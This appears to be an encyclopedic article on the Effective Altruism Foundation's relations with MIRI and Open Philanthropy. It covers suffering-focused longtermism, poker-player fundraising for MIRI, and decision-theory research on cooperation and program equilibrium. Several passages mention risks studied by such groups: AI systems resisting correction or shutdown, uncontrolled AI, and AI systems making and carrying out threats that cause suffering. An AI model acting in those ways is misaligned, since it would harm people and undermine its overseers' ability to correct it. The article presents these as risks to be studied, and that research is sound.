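# The Effective Altruism Foundation's relations with MIRI, Open Philanthropy and other longtermists

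## What was the Effective Altruism Foundation, and how did its aims differ from those of other longtermists?

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a group of non-profit organisations that developed in Switzerland and Germany in the 2010s and moved its headquarters to London in 2019. It was part of effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement whose followers try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. EAF first worked on global poverty and the treatment of animals. Its main aim later became preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, especially suffering that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. EAF has closed, but its research project, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which was renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020, continues as an independent charity. EAF was never part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a British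 organisation that people often confused it with.

Most longtermist groups in the movement worried most about human extinction. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which works on the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. EAF helped fund its work through Raising for Effective Giving (REG), a project that collects donations from professional poker players.

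Open Philanthropy, a much larger body, mainly gave away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It funded work on global health, farm animal welfare and, from 2015, AI safety. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

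### From Basel to London

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) succeeded two Swiss associations, Effective Altruism Switzerland and GBS Switzerland, the local chapter of a German foundation called the Giordano Bruno Stiftung. According to EAF's *ANBI Information*, a notice for Dutch donors, GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to the new foundation in November 2015, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved a month later. In its list of projects, EAF dated its community building in the German-speaking countries from 2012, before the legal entity existed.

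Adriano Mannino, a philosopher, co-founded the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and was its president until he resigned. EAF announced at the time that he resigned partly over strategic differences with the management. Lucius Caviola describes himself as a co-founder and former director of EAF, and Jonas Vollmer describes himself as a co-founder and former co-executive director of CLR.

FRI has a separate origin. Brian Tomasik had published essays on utilitarianism on his website since 2006. In July 2013 he ran a Facebook poll to name an organisation that would study future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. The month matches the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*, which lists no expenses for 2013 because volunteers did all the work. EAF later wrote that it had founded the project in 2013, but this must be shorthand, since EAF did not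 yet exist under that name.

Research was a small part of the work in these first years. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Effective Altruism* names as early beneficiaries charities that hand out bed nets, deworming pills or cash, together with Animal Charity Evaluators, which compares animal charities as GiveWell compares those that fight poverty. By the Effective Altruism Foundation's accounts, donors gave the two associations roughly 795,000 Swiss francs in 2014, of which 62% went on to other organisations and under 4% to research. Another 14% paid for Sentience Politics, a think tank that launched ballot initiatives on behalf of animals. In Zurich 60% of voters approved a counterproposal to its initiative on sustainable nutrition in 2017, but a few months later 67% of voters in Basel rejected a similar initiative. EAF's clearest success on poverty came in November 2019, when 70% of Zurich's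 voters accepted a plan that raised the city's spending on development aid from about $3 million to $8 million a year.

The accounts also show that the priorities moved in 2016, when FRI received half of the donations that EAF could spend freely, about 439,000 francs out of 878,000. That September two FRI researchers, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, published the new programme's founding text, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They objected that people tend to discuss humanity's future as a choice between extinction and utopia, although humanity, or an AI system with the wrong goals, might instead colonise space and produce suffering on a cosmic scale.

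The change took some years. In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) still gave FRI only a third of the budget and divided the rest among fundraising, community building and research on wild animals. Sentience Politics had by then become independent. EAF gave up its community work in 2018, and in January 2019 the wild-animal project left to form the Wild Animal Initiative with another group. In its plans for 2020, EAF admitted that at the end of 2018 it had still been "substantially uncertain" about its strategic goals. During 2019 it settled on astronomical suffering as its focus. It also moved from Berlin to London that year, with a team of six, to attract staff more easily and to be near colleagues there and in Oxford.

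The foundation began using the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020, though its legal entities kept the name EAF. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that outsiders, and by then its own staff, found the research project's old name "confusing and grandiose", and that British law protects the word "institute". The staff also kept the word "suffering" out of the new name and put it in the tagline, because academics tended to associate it with direct charity or activism. A new British charity, registered in July 2021, took over CLR's operations at the end of that year. Open Charities' *Center On Long-Term Risk* lists EAF as an additional name for the charity.

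What remained of EAF collected donations for CLR. It also paid out some grants on CLR's advice until late 2024, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*. The Swiss foundation went into formal liquidation on 16 December 2024 and now describes itself on its website as "no longer active as of 2025".

### Extinction, suffering and the long term

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority. It appeals to people largely because far more beings may live in the future than live today, so even a small change in how their lives go could outweigh most of what one can do for the present. EAF and MIRI could both accept this view but disagree about which change to seek.

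An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) includes two standard examples, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Many writers use the term as if it meant only extinction, which leaves out what life would be like if humanity survived.

EAF's researchers focused on s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *S-risks*, a talk that brought the idea to a wider audience of effective altruists, Max Daniel (2017) added that the amount must be significant relative to the suffering expected in the future anyway. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, distinguishes between suffering that is a by-product of some large project, suffering that powerful agents inflict on purpose, and suffering that arises with no agent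 involved. EAF staff expected that most victims of suffering on this scale would be artificial minds.

The two kinds of risk overlap. If humanity survived in permanent misery, that would be both an existential catastrophe and suffering on an astronomical scale. But a future could also contain an immense number of happy beings and a smaller, still astronomical, number of tormented ones. That would realise an s-risk, but most people who worry about existential risk would count it as a success with a terrible flaw.

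Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. The most extreme is the strictest form of negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts. Milder views accept that happiness is good but hold that it takes a great deal of it to make up for agony. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) states a milder view in *About us*, where it writes that suffering, especially extreme suffering, "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness".

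People did not have to hold such a view to support EAF. In its plans for 2020, EAF advised people to donate if they cared about the long-term future, found its strategy sound, and met at least one of three further conditions: they gave significant credence to some form of suffering-focused ethics, they thought s-risks "not unlikely" compared with very good futures, or they thought work on s-risks was especially neglected and reasonably tractable, so that an extra dollar would go further there. Only the first of these three conditions is about values. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could meet either of the others, which are judgements of fact.

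### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the moral weights matter. Suppose that extinction has a value of 0, and that if humanity survives, the future has a 95% chance of being good (+100) and a 5% chance of being terrible (−100). Survival is then worth 95 − 5 = 90 on average. Project A raises the chance of survival by 1 percentage point, so it is worth 0.01 × 90 = 0.9. Project B does not change the chance of survival, but it lowers the overall chance of a terrible future by 0.1 percentage points and makes the future neutral instead, so it is worth 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Anyone who accepts these numbers should fund A.

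If a donor counts the terrible future *w* times as heavily, project A becomes worth 0.01 × (95 − 5*w*) and project B becomes worth 0.1 × *w*.

| Weight on the terrible future (*w*) | Value of project A | Value of project B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 0.00 | 1.90 |
| 30 | −0.55 | 3.00 |

The ranking of A and B reverses at a weight of a little over 6. A donor with a weight of 10 prefers B by more than two to one but is still glad to see others fund A. Above 19, the value of A becomes negative, and by this arithmetic the donor should regard an increase in the chance of human survival as a harm.

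That change of sign is why other longtermists were uneasy about suffering-focused views. It is harder to work with someone whose theory implies that your project should fail than with someone who ranks it second. The arithmetic doesn't imply that such a donor should oppose A in practice, and there are good reasons not to, including doubt about one's own moral theory and the gains from cooperating with people who hold another. CLR professes "commonsensical value pluralism" and a strong focus on cooperation. Still, by EAF's account, the two camps had collaborated little before 2018, even though they overlapped in philosophy and in their concern with AI. EAF responded to criticism by doing less public moral advocacy and more research, and in 2019 it agreed with Open Philanthropy staff on norms for writing about the long-term future.

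The same example, with the weight back at 1, shows how factual beliefs can favor s-risk work. One such belief is that work on s-risks is so neglected that the money for B buys ten times the effect, a full percentage point. B is then worth 1.0 and narrowly beats A. Another is pessimism about the future. If B's effect stays fixed at a tenth of a point, the chance of a terrible future must exceed 45% for B to beat A. If B instead always removes a fiftieth of the risk, as in the original case, the threshold is 25%.

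Many longtermists think even 25% is far too high. They argue that a civilisation able to shape the cosmos would presumably try to make it good, and that hardly anyone would try to make it as bad as possible, so the best futures are much likelier than the worst. EAF's research on conflict challenges this argument, because threats supply a motive for deliberate harm. An agent that takes no pleasure in suffering may still threaten to create it if the other side cares about preventing it, and may carry out the threat if the other side refuses to yield. In the preface to its research agenda, EAF suggested that such threats, made by powerful AI systems or by people with AI to assist them, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. The mechanism is coherent, and threats are common in human history, but the size of the risk depends on how often advanced AI systems would make threats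 and carry them out, which is uncertain.

### What both camps wanted from AI

Project A in the example only makes survival more likely. Real work on extinction risk seldom does only that, especially in AI. MIRI fears that an AI system its makers cannot control might kill everyone, and Althaus and Gloor raised the possibility that such a system might also fill the universe with suffering. Research that keeps the system under control may therefore reduce both risks. But the two aims do not fully overlap. EAF listed "near misses" among the topics it considered very important. The worry is that an AI system with almost the right goals could cause more suffering than one with goals quite foreign to ours, because it might create a great many sentient beings and treat them badly.

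EAF's interests were even closer to those of other longtermists on the question of conflict between AI systems. EAF wanted to know how these systems could make credible commitments and bargain without destructive fights, and a war between them could cause human extinction as easily as it could cause extreme suffering. In May 2019, EAF held a workshop on "Preventing disvalue from AI" in the San Francisco Bay Area for 21 researchers from institutions including MIRI, the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Unlike EAF, most of these institutions did not prioritize preventing suffering over preventing extinction, but they had reason to attend because people worried about either outcome wanted AI that stays under control and does not end in conflict.

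## Why did a foundation focused on suffering raise money for MIRI, and how much?

EAF supported MIRI mainly by finding donors for it through Raising for Effective Giving (REG). REG began in the summer of 2014, when EAF's predecessors still worked mostly on poverty and animals. MIRI was one of many charities that REG's donors could choose. The arrangement therefore looks stranger in hindsight than it did at the start, but EAF continued it after its own aims had changed.

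### How REG worked

EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* lists REG's founders as four professional poker players, Liv Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Phil Gruissem and Stefan Huber. Other accounts list EAF in place of Huber. The founders launched REG at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas, and members pledged at least 2% of their income. REG chose poker because professionals routinely calculate odds, which should make them receptive to arguments about cost-effectiveness, and because some win very large sums. Martin Jacobson, who won $10 million at the World Series that year, gave $250,000 of it through REG.

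Members could give to charities that hand out bed nets or cash, to campaigns against factory farming, to groups seeking legal rights for apes, or to MIRI. MIRI was the only AI safety research group among the early beneficiaries, though REG also supported the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills and ran a summer programme with MIRI.

Much of the money came from matching drives, in which a rich donor promises to add a dollar for every dollar that other people give to certain charities, up to a limit. Poker players put up the matching money, and REG administered the drives.

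### Why MIRI?

In its review of its 2018 fundraising and its plans for the following two years, EAF did not explain why REG chose MIRI. Readers have to infer the reasons from what its researchers wrote and what its donors wanted.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argued that s-risks are comparable in severity to the risk of extinction, and that an AI far more capable than humans could either cause such suffering or prevent it. On this view, MIRI's research might reduce both s-risks and the risk of extinction. Kaj Sotala had worked for MIRI before joining FRI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*.

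But this argument supports some AI safety work, not necessarily MIRI's. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) pointed out that futures in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity may differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. Gloor therefore recommended "fail-safe" measures, which steer AI away from the worst outcomes even if it never reaches the best ones. Avoiding the worst outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right, and people with very different moral views could support it.

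Some of MIRI's work at the time fits that description better than the rest. In a 2015 review of its research, MIRI listed papers on error tolerance, including one on corrigibility, which means that an AI system does not resist correction or shutdown. It also listed papers on giving AI systems the right values. Success in that work could be very good, but partial success could produce systems with almost the right goals, the "near misses" that worried EAF.

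The effect of safety research on suffering depends heavily on how often it leads to near misses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that uncontrolled AI produces 10 units of suffering on average, well-controlled AI produces 2, and a near miss produces 100. Research that turns an uncontrolled outcome into a controlled one prevents 8 units, but research that turns it into a near miss adds 90. On these figures, safety research reduces expected suffering only if fewer than about 8% of the outcomes it changes become near misses. Nobody knows the real figures, and someone who prioritizes preventing suffering could reasonably think MIRI's work helps, does harm or makes little difference.

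In *My donations past and present*, Brian Tomasik, whose essays led to FRI, endorsed donations to MIRI while working for FRI in 2014. MIRI lists $26,010 in gifts from him, but he has also expressed doubts about whether its work reduces suffering. So the belief that safer AI means less suffering had some support inside the foundation, but was not its settled view.

The donors' wishes explain more. In 2015 Ruairi Donnelly, REG's executive director, reported meeting more donors who wanted to fund work on the far future, and hoped to move more money to it. In 2018 the poker player Aaron Merchak put up a matching pool specifically for MIRI and REG. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) could hardly have persuaded these people to fund research on s-risks instead. In its review of 2018, it called s-risks from AI "particularly ill-suited" for fundraising outside the effective altruism community.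 In its plans for 2019, EAF recommended itself, not MIRI, as the best option for donors who shared its suffering-focused views and interest in the long-term future.

REG also raised money for its parent, GBS Switzerland, the association that became EAF. In its first four quarters, up to June 2015, REG reported raising about $617,000, of which $178,000 went to GBS Switzerland and $53,000 to MIRI. If REG had offered players only charities concerned with suffering, it would probably have had fewer members and raised less for everyone, including EAF.

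The best-supported explanation is that donors wanted to give to MIRI and that REG began as a general fundraiser. EAF may also have hoped for MIRI's help in return. EAF's researchers developed a theoretical case for cooperating with people who have other values, and MIRI staff attended its 2019 workshop. But there is no sign of a bargain, and REG treated MIRI much as it treated the charities that distribute bed nets.

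### What MIRI received

The first matching drive for MIRI took place during its winter 2015 fundraiser. A player known as Ferruell had been matching gifts in the Russian poker community for some time. When donations slowed, Boeree announced the match on Twitter, and Ferruell agreed to match up to $50,000 given through REG's donation page. About $30,000 had already come in. The full $50,000 would have been under 3% of MIRI's planned budget of $1,825,000 for the next year.

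The drives soon grew. In December 2017 the players Dan Smith, Martin Crowley and Tom Crowley joined REG in offering $1 million to match gifts to ten organisations, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017). MIRI was the only one of the ten working on global catastrophic risks. Its supporters had reached its $300,000 matching cap by 27 December.

Smith's next campaign, the Double Up Drive, began in November 2018 with matching funds of $940,000 for eight charities working on present-day problems and $200,000 from Merchak for MIRI and REG. Tom Crowley added half of his winnings from a fantasy sports championship. Donors used up the matching funds a day early, and Martin Crowley matched the last day's gifts. The matching money came to over $2.7 million, but MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* puts the share that matched gifts to MIRI at $229,000. That was about 24% of the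 $951,817 MIRI raised in its five-week campaign.

The players gave the matching money and REG only administered it, so the total of these sums should not be counted as EAF's support for MIRI. In MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a public list updated in April 2026, REG's total is $204,167, less than half of the 2017 and 2018 matches combined. MIRI must therefore record most of the matching money under other names. Each contributor's total includes any matching funds their gifts attracted, so some of the players' money may appear under the donors whose gifts they matched. The $204,167 may also include gifts made through REG's page during Ferruell's match.

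When MIRI updated its list in November 2021, Open Philanthropy's total was $14,758,050, about 72 times REG's. By April 2026, Open Philanthropy's total had risen to $15,925,143, while REG's had not changed. The poker drives helped MIRI meet its targets in some winters, but MIRI never depended on them to keep operating.

### REG's results in 2018

REG had its best documented year in 2018. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) reported that it had raised $5,160,435 that players would not otherwise have given. About 34% of this, or roughly $1.75 million, was for longtermist charities, so most of the longtermist money probably went to organisations other than MIRI. The share was more than twice the 15% or so that EAF had predicted in December 2018. It probably excludes gifts to EAF and REG, since EAF described the total as money for other charities and removed such gifts from its figures for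 2014 and 2015.

EAF made a serious attempt to find out whether the players gave money they would otherwise have kept. Donors and matchers together gave $5,437,174 in the Double Up Drive, and EAF credited itself with only $3,251,377 of this. For each donor of $10,000 or more, staff looked at past giving and asked the donor and the charity what would have happened without the match. When they learned nothing, they assumed that the match had caused only 10% of the gift. The average share caused by the match came to 15%, which they applied to smaller donors. The total they counted implies a share nearer 20%, and EAF did not explain the gap, but either figure is modest for a matching campaign.

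EAF was much less cautious about the matchers. It counted all $2,718,587 of their money because they had learned about effective altruism through REG. That is more than half of REG's result for the year, and counting all of it assumes that the players would have given nothing to such charities without REG. EAF conceded that some people would probably have come across these ideas anyway, but considered the effect minor and made no adjustment. If half of the matching money would have gone to good charities regardless, REG's result falls to about $3.8 million. The players also had charitable interests of their own. The 2017 and 2018 drives, for example, included funds that pay bail for poor defendants.

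EAF put REG's expenses for the year at $68,505, and added $150,000 for what its staff could have earned and donated in well-paid jobs. Counting both, REG raised about $24 for every dollar of cost, or $17 using the lower figure for money raised. These ratios somewhat overstate the return on that year's spending, because EAF attributed the result mainly to fundraising it had done in earlier years.

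### The case for giving to REG instead of MIRI

If REG raised several dollars for each dollar it spent, a supporter of MIRI might do better to give to REG than to MIRI. Michael Dickens, an effective altruist deciding where to donate in 2015, made this calculation using REG's early figures. He assumed that REG had spent $100,000 by June 2015 and weighted each dollar raised by how much good it would do, once assuming that MIRI was the best charity and once assuming that Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) was.

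| Where the money went | Raised | Weight if MIRI is best | Weight if ACE is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBS Switzerland | $178,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ACE | $25,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Groups promoting vegetarianism | $100,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unconventional animal groups | $45,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| MIRI | $53,000 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Others, mostly against poverty | $216,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the first set of weights, the money REG raised did about as much good as $156,000 given to MIRI, so a dollar given to REG was worth $1.56 given to MIRI. With the second set, it was worth $1.45 given to ACE. Dickens could not decide between AI safety and animals, and liked REG because a dollar given to it did more good than a dollar given to the charity it was compared with, whichever weights were used. Someone who cared only about MIRI should have given to it directly, since each dollar REG spent had raised only 53 cents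 for MIRI.

The same table helps explain how people with doubts about MIRI could support REG. If ACE is best and gifts to MIRI are worthless, a dollar given to REG still does as much good as $1.35 given to ACE. REG would fall below break-even only if a dollar given to MIRI did about two-thirds as much harm as a dollar given to ACE did good.

Dickens gave that year's entire donation budget to REG, but readers found several weak points in the argument. One doubted that MIRI's researchers had a track record that justified its ambitions. If they didn't, the first set of weights is wrong. Staff of the careers charity 80,000 Hours replied that REG would probably not exist without them, which raised the possibility that several organisations were claiming credit for the same donations.

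Dickens (2015), in *More on REG's Room for More Funding*, estimated that REG could spend another $100,000 well, although its staff believed that about 70% of high-earning poker players had already heard of it. Much of the hoped-for growth was in daily fantasy sports, in which people bet on teams they assemble from real athletes. One commenter objected that successful fantasy players, unlike poker stars, tend to be private people with no public image to protect, and that American states might ban daily fantasy sports. Dickens later added a note withdrawing the claim about REG's need for funds.

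Dickens had said he would probably stop giving if REG's return fell to five dollars per dollar spent and it did not raise more for the far future. In 2018, REG did better than he had required on both counts. Tom Crowley's winnings came from fantasy sports, though he was a poker player who had already funded the 2017 drive.

### REG after 2019

EAF nevertheless chose not to expand REG. In its plans for 2020, it said that raising money for other charities did not directly serve its main priorities and that REG was hard to scale up. It planned to maintain REG and keep supporting longtermist organisations through it. In 2018, staff had already focused on donors they knew and no longer sought many new ones, and by the end of that year EAF had stopped letting donors earmark donations for REG. By then, EAF considered s-risk research more neglected than fundraising and thought itself better suited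 to the research.

The EA Forum still described REG as active in January 2022, but by April 2026 MIRI had moved it to its list of past contributors, meaning MIRI had credited REG with less than $500 in the preceding five years. The matching drives continued after REG's part in funding MIRI ended. The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving to effective charities, says in *You donate, they match* that the Double Up Drive became an independent American non-profit and one of its partners. On its website, the Double Up Drive collects money to match gifts in its next campaign.

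## What did the foundation's researchers share with MIRI in decision theory, and where did they differ?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. The most common view among philosophers is that an agent should consider only what its act would cause. Researchers at MIRI and in EAF's circle both doubted this, because it gives odd advice when other agents can predict the agent's choice or reason the same way, as copies of an AI system might. They did not all agree on a replacement. MIRI developed functional decision theory. EAF had no official decision theory, but Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, who published with its research project, explored evidential approaches.

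### Three rules for one dilemma

Suppose two near-copies of an AI system play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes. Nothing done in one room affects the other, so the agent treats its copy's move as fixed. Defecting then earns 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. The agent therefore defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

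In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it is evidence for. Let *p* be the probability that the other player's choice matches the agent's. Cooperating is then worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. The agent cooperates if *p* is greater than 5/7, about 71%.

In functional decision theory, an agent considers what follows if its decision procedure gives a certain output. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) compares two copies of an agent to two calculators working out the same sum. If both players run the same procedure, they either both cooperate and get 3 or both defect and get 1, so the agent cooperates.

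The evidential and functional theories can recommend different choices when two people's choices match for some reason other than a shared decision procedure. Suppose two strangers have taken a drug from the same batch, which makes people either generous or selfish, so their choices match 80% of the time. An evidential agent that takes this correlation at face value values cooperating at 2.4 and defecting at 1.8, so it cooperates. A functional agent defects, because the match comes from the drug rather than from a shared procedure.

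Defenders of evidential decision theory answer such cases with the tickle defence. An agent who has taken the drug can notice that she feels generous, and she then learns nothing more about the other player from her choice. The usual example is an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that one shouldn't smoke, although smoking is harmless in the story. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the tickle defence can handle this example and recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

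Their own theory has trouble with near-copies. According to *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, it has no agreed formal account of how much one procedure's output determines another's when the two are only similar, and it may not support as much cooperation as its proponents want. The evidential formula works for any value of *p*, although someone still has to estimate *p*.

### The termite letter

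Yudkowsky and Soares base their case against the evidential theory on a harder example, XOR blackmail. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse. The letter explains this rule.

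| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She is someone who pays | Letter comes, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| She is someone who refuses | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 |

Once she has the letter, paying would prove that her house is free of termites and refusing would prove that it has them, so an evidential agent pays. But her payment does nothing about termites, and anyone who can predict her can take her money by sending her well-chosen good news. Causal and functional agents both refuse. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the evidential agent pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

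One evidential reply is that she should have settled the matter earlier. If the chance of termites is 1%, someone who refuses expects to lose $10,000 and someone who pays expects to lose $10,990. An evidential agent who could commit before any letter came would therefore commit to refusing. An "updateless" agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before receiving the news, even if it never made a commitment. This answers the example, but it implies that followers of the ordinary evidential theory would want to stop following it in advance. Causal decision theory has a similar problem, since a causal agent that expects to be copied tomorrow would commit today to cooperating with its copies.

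Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggested another reply. If the predictor works by simulating the woman, she cannot know as she reads the letter whether she is real or simulated. This uncertainty makes her reasoning more updateless.

Whether she then refuses depends on how she reasons about her own existence. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation. If she keeps her estimate of the chance of termites at 1% whatever she does, paying is a waste. But she might give more weight to worlds in which more versions of her read the letter. If she pays, the letter has two readers in the world without termites and one in the world with them; if she refuses, those numbers are reversed. Her estimate is about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses. That difference is worth nearly $15,000 to her, so she still pays. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*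 argues that rules that give this extra weight have independent support, and that a bad fit with evidential decision theory is no reason to drop them.

Academic philosophers have criticised both sides. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), Isaacs and Levinstein, who had earlier written on functional decision theory with Soares, agree with the old charge that the evidential theory tells people to choose the act that would be the best news instead of the one that would have the best results. Wolfgang Schwarz, in a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, starts from the standard view that it is sometimes better to be irrational. If that is right, the fact that functional agents end up richer doesn't prove that they choose well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a problem is fair if it rewards people for what they choose and not for how they arrive at it.

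### Cooperating with distant civilisations

The best-known idea from this work at FRI does not require choosing between evidential and functional decision theory. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argued that we should help agents we can never meet because they probably decide as we do. He called this multiverse-wide superrationality, later known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. He thought of it after a conversation with Lukas Gloor, and he asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky had written a great deal, to comment on a draft.

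The argument starts with a game for 20 people who think alike. Each can either give every other player $2 or keep $5. Keeping the money is better whatever the others do, but each player gets only $5 if everyone keeps it, compared with $38 if everyone gives. A player who expects the others to reason as she does should give. Oesterheld thought this seldom matters on Earth, because people differ too much and usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices.

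If the universe is infinite, or one of many, it probably contains an immense number of intelligent beings, some of whom think about such problems as we do, and many of whom have other goals. Imagine someone who cares only about suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. She can do 1 unit of good by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value art or happiness. Elsewhere, an art lover in a world already full of art could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If she promotes what the art lover values, that is evidence that agents like the art lover promote what she values, in which case both get more of what they want.

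The cooperating agents don't need to be able to repay a favour or check that it happened. Oesterheld concluded that they should all pursue the same weighted sum of their goals, each in its own part of the universe. In practice he recommended moral pluralism, cooperation between people on Earth, and work to ensure that future AI systems reason correctly about decision theory. He thought the last of these, which was close to MIRI's own research, might be among the best projects then known to effective altruists.

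The argument also gave people with suffering-focused views a reason for restraint. If they try to make society care more about suffering at the expense of other values, they should expect people with opposite priorities to promote their own values in the same way elsewhere. EAF used this cooperation argument in its part of the 2019 guidelines.

A causal decision theorist rejects nearly all of this from the start, and no experiment can refute her. If two copies cooperate and benefit, she will say that the other copy would have cooperated anyway and that defecting would have brought a larger gain. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers sided with the causal theory on Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% sided against it.

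Others accept the theory but doubt that the correlations are strong enough. Oesterheld replies that weak correlations can still have a large total effect if there are enough agents. Suppose that 99.99% of distant agents are unaffected by how we decide, but that a billion others are each 1% more likely to cooperate if we do. We should then expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. This answer works only if the influences are largely independent. If they are all linked, the same figures mean a 1% chance of influencing all billion agents and a 99% chance of influencing none, which is a much less comfortable basis for action.

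Some agents may also be disposed to do the opposite of what we do, but Oesterheld argued that this can't be the general pattern, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree.

It is harder to say what cooperation would consist of, because we know little about what distant agents want, and their options may look nothing like ours. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* mentions unpublished work arguing that this difference in options makes the whole idea irrelevant. The FAQ replies that agents could all make the same abstract commitment to benefit the values of those they cooperate with, and leave the details for later. That seems possible, but whoever has to carry out the commitment would still face most of the difficulty.

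Supporters have made rough guesses at the idea's importance. Lukas Finnveden estimated that it makes work on AI systems that benefit other value systems 1.5 to 10 times more valuable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated that having all the relevant answers would be 5–10% as valuable as having the answers on alignment, and later thought some of his inputs were too low.

### Programs that read each other's code

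Two AI systems might not need to guess how alike they are if each could read the other's code. Game theorists study this as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before choosing an action. In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an interview, includes the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system that allocates its donations.

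The simplest solution, which dates from the 1980s, is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It works, but one extra space in the other program's code prevents cooperation.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a sturdier method, developed at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Yudkowsky was one of its six authors. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, rather than waiting for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system proves "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it also proves the statement.

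Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. A proof of A would make B true, and a proof of B would make A true, so a proof of "A and B" would make "A and B" true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Both programs find it and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could safely defect for a higher payoff. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

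In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) replaced the proofs with simulation. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs play each other, the first may simulate the second, which simulates the first, and so on, but eventually one of them cooperates outright. The programs further up the chain copy that choice, so both players always cooperate. The chain takes 1/ε calls on average, counting the first. If ε is 5%, the average is 20 calls, and about one chain in a hundred exceeds 90.

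Oesterheld's program loses little by sometimes cooperating outright. With the payoffs used above and ε at 5%, a program that always defects earns an average of 1.2 against it, compared with the 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

Simulation has a practical advantage for AI, because anyone with the code and enough computing power can run a large neural network, even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about it. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) developed programs that achieve a much wider range of equilibria. They also proved that without a shared source of random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every equilibrium available to programs that compare code.

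The two lines of work are closely related. In his 2018 paper, Oesterheld credits an online comment by Jessica Taylor, which described nearly the same program, and a conversation with Abram Demski. Both have worked at MIRI. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that the proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other. He differed from MIRI here mainly in method, and little of the disagreement between evidential and functional decision theory was involved.

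### Making threats less harmful

EAF had another reason to study agents that can read each other's code. Such agents can make credible promises but also credible threats, and EAF feared that threats between AI systems might cause immense suffering.

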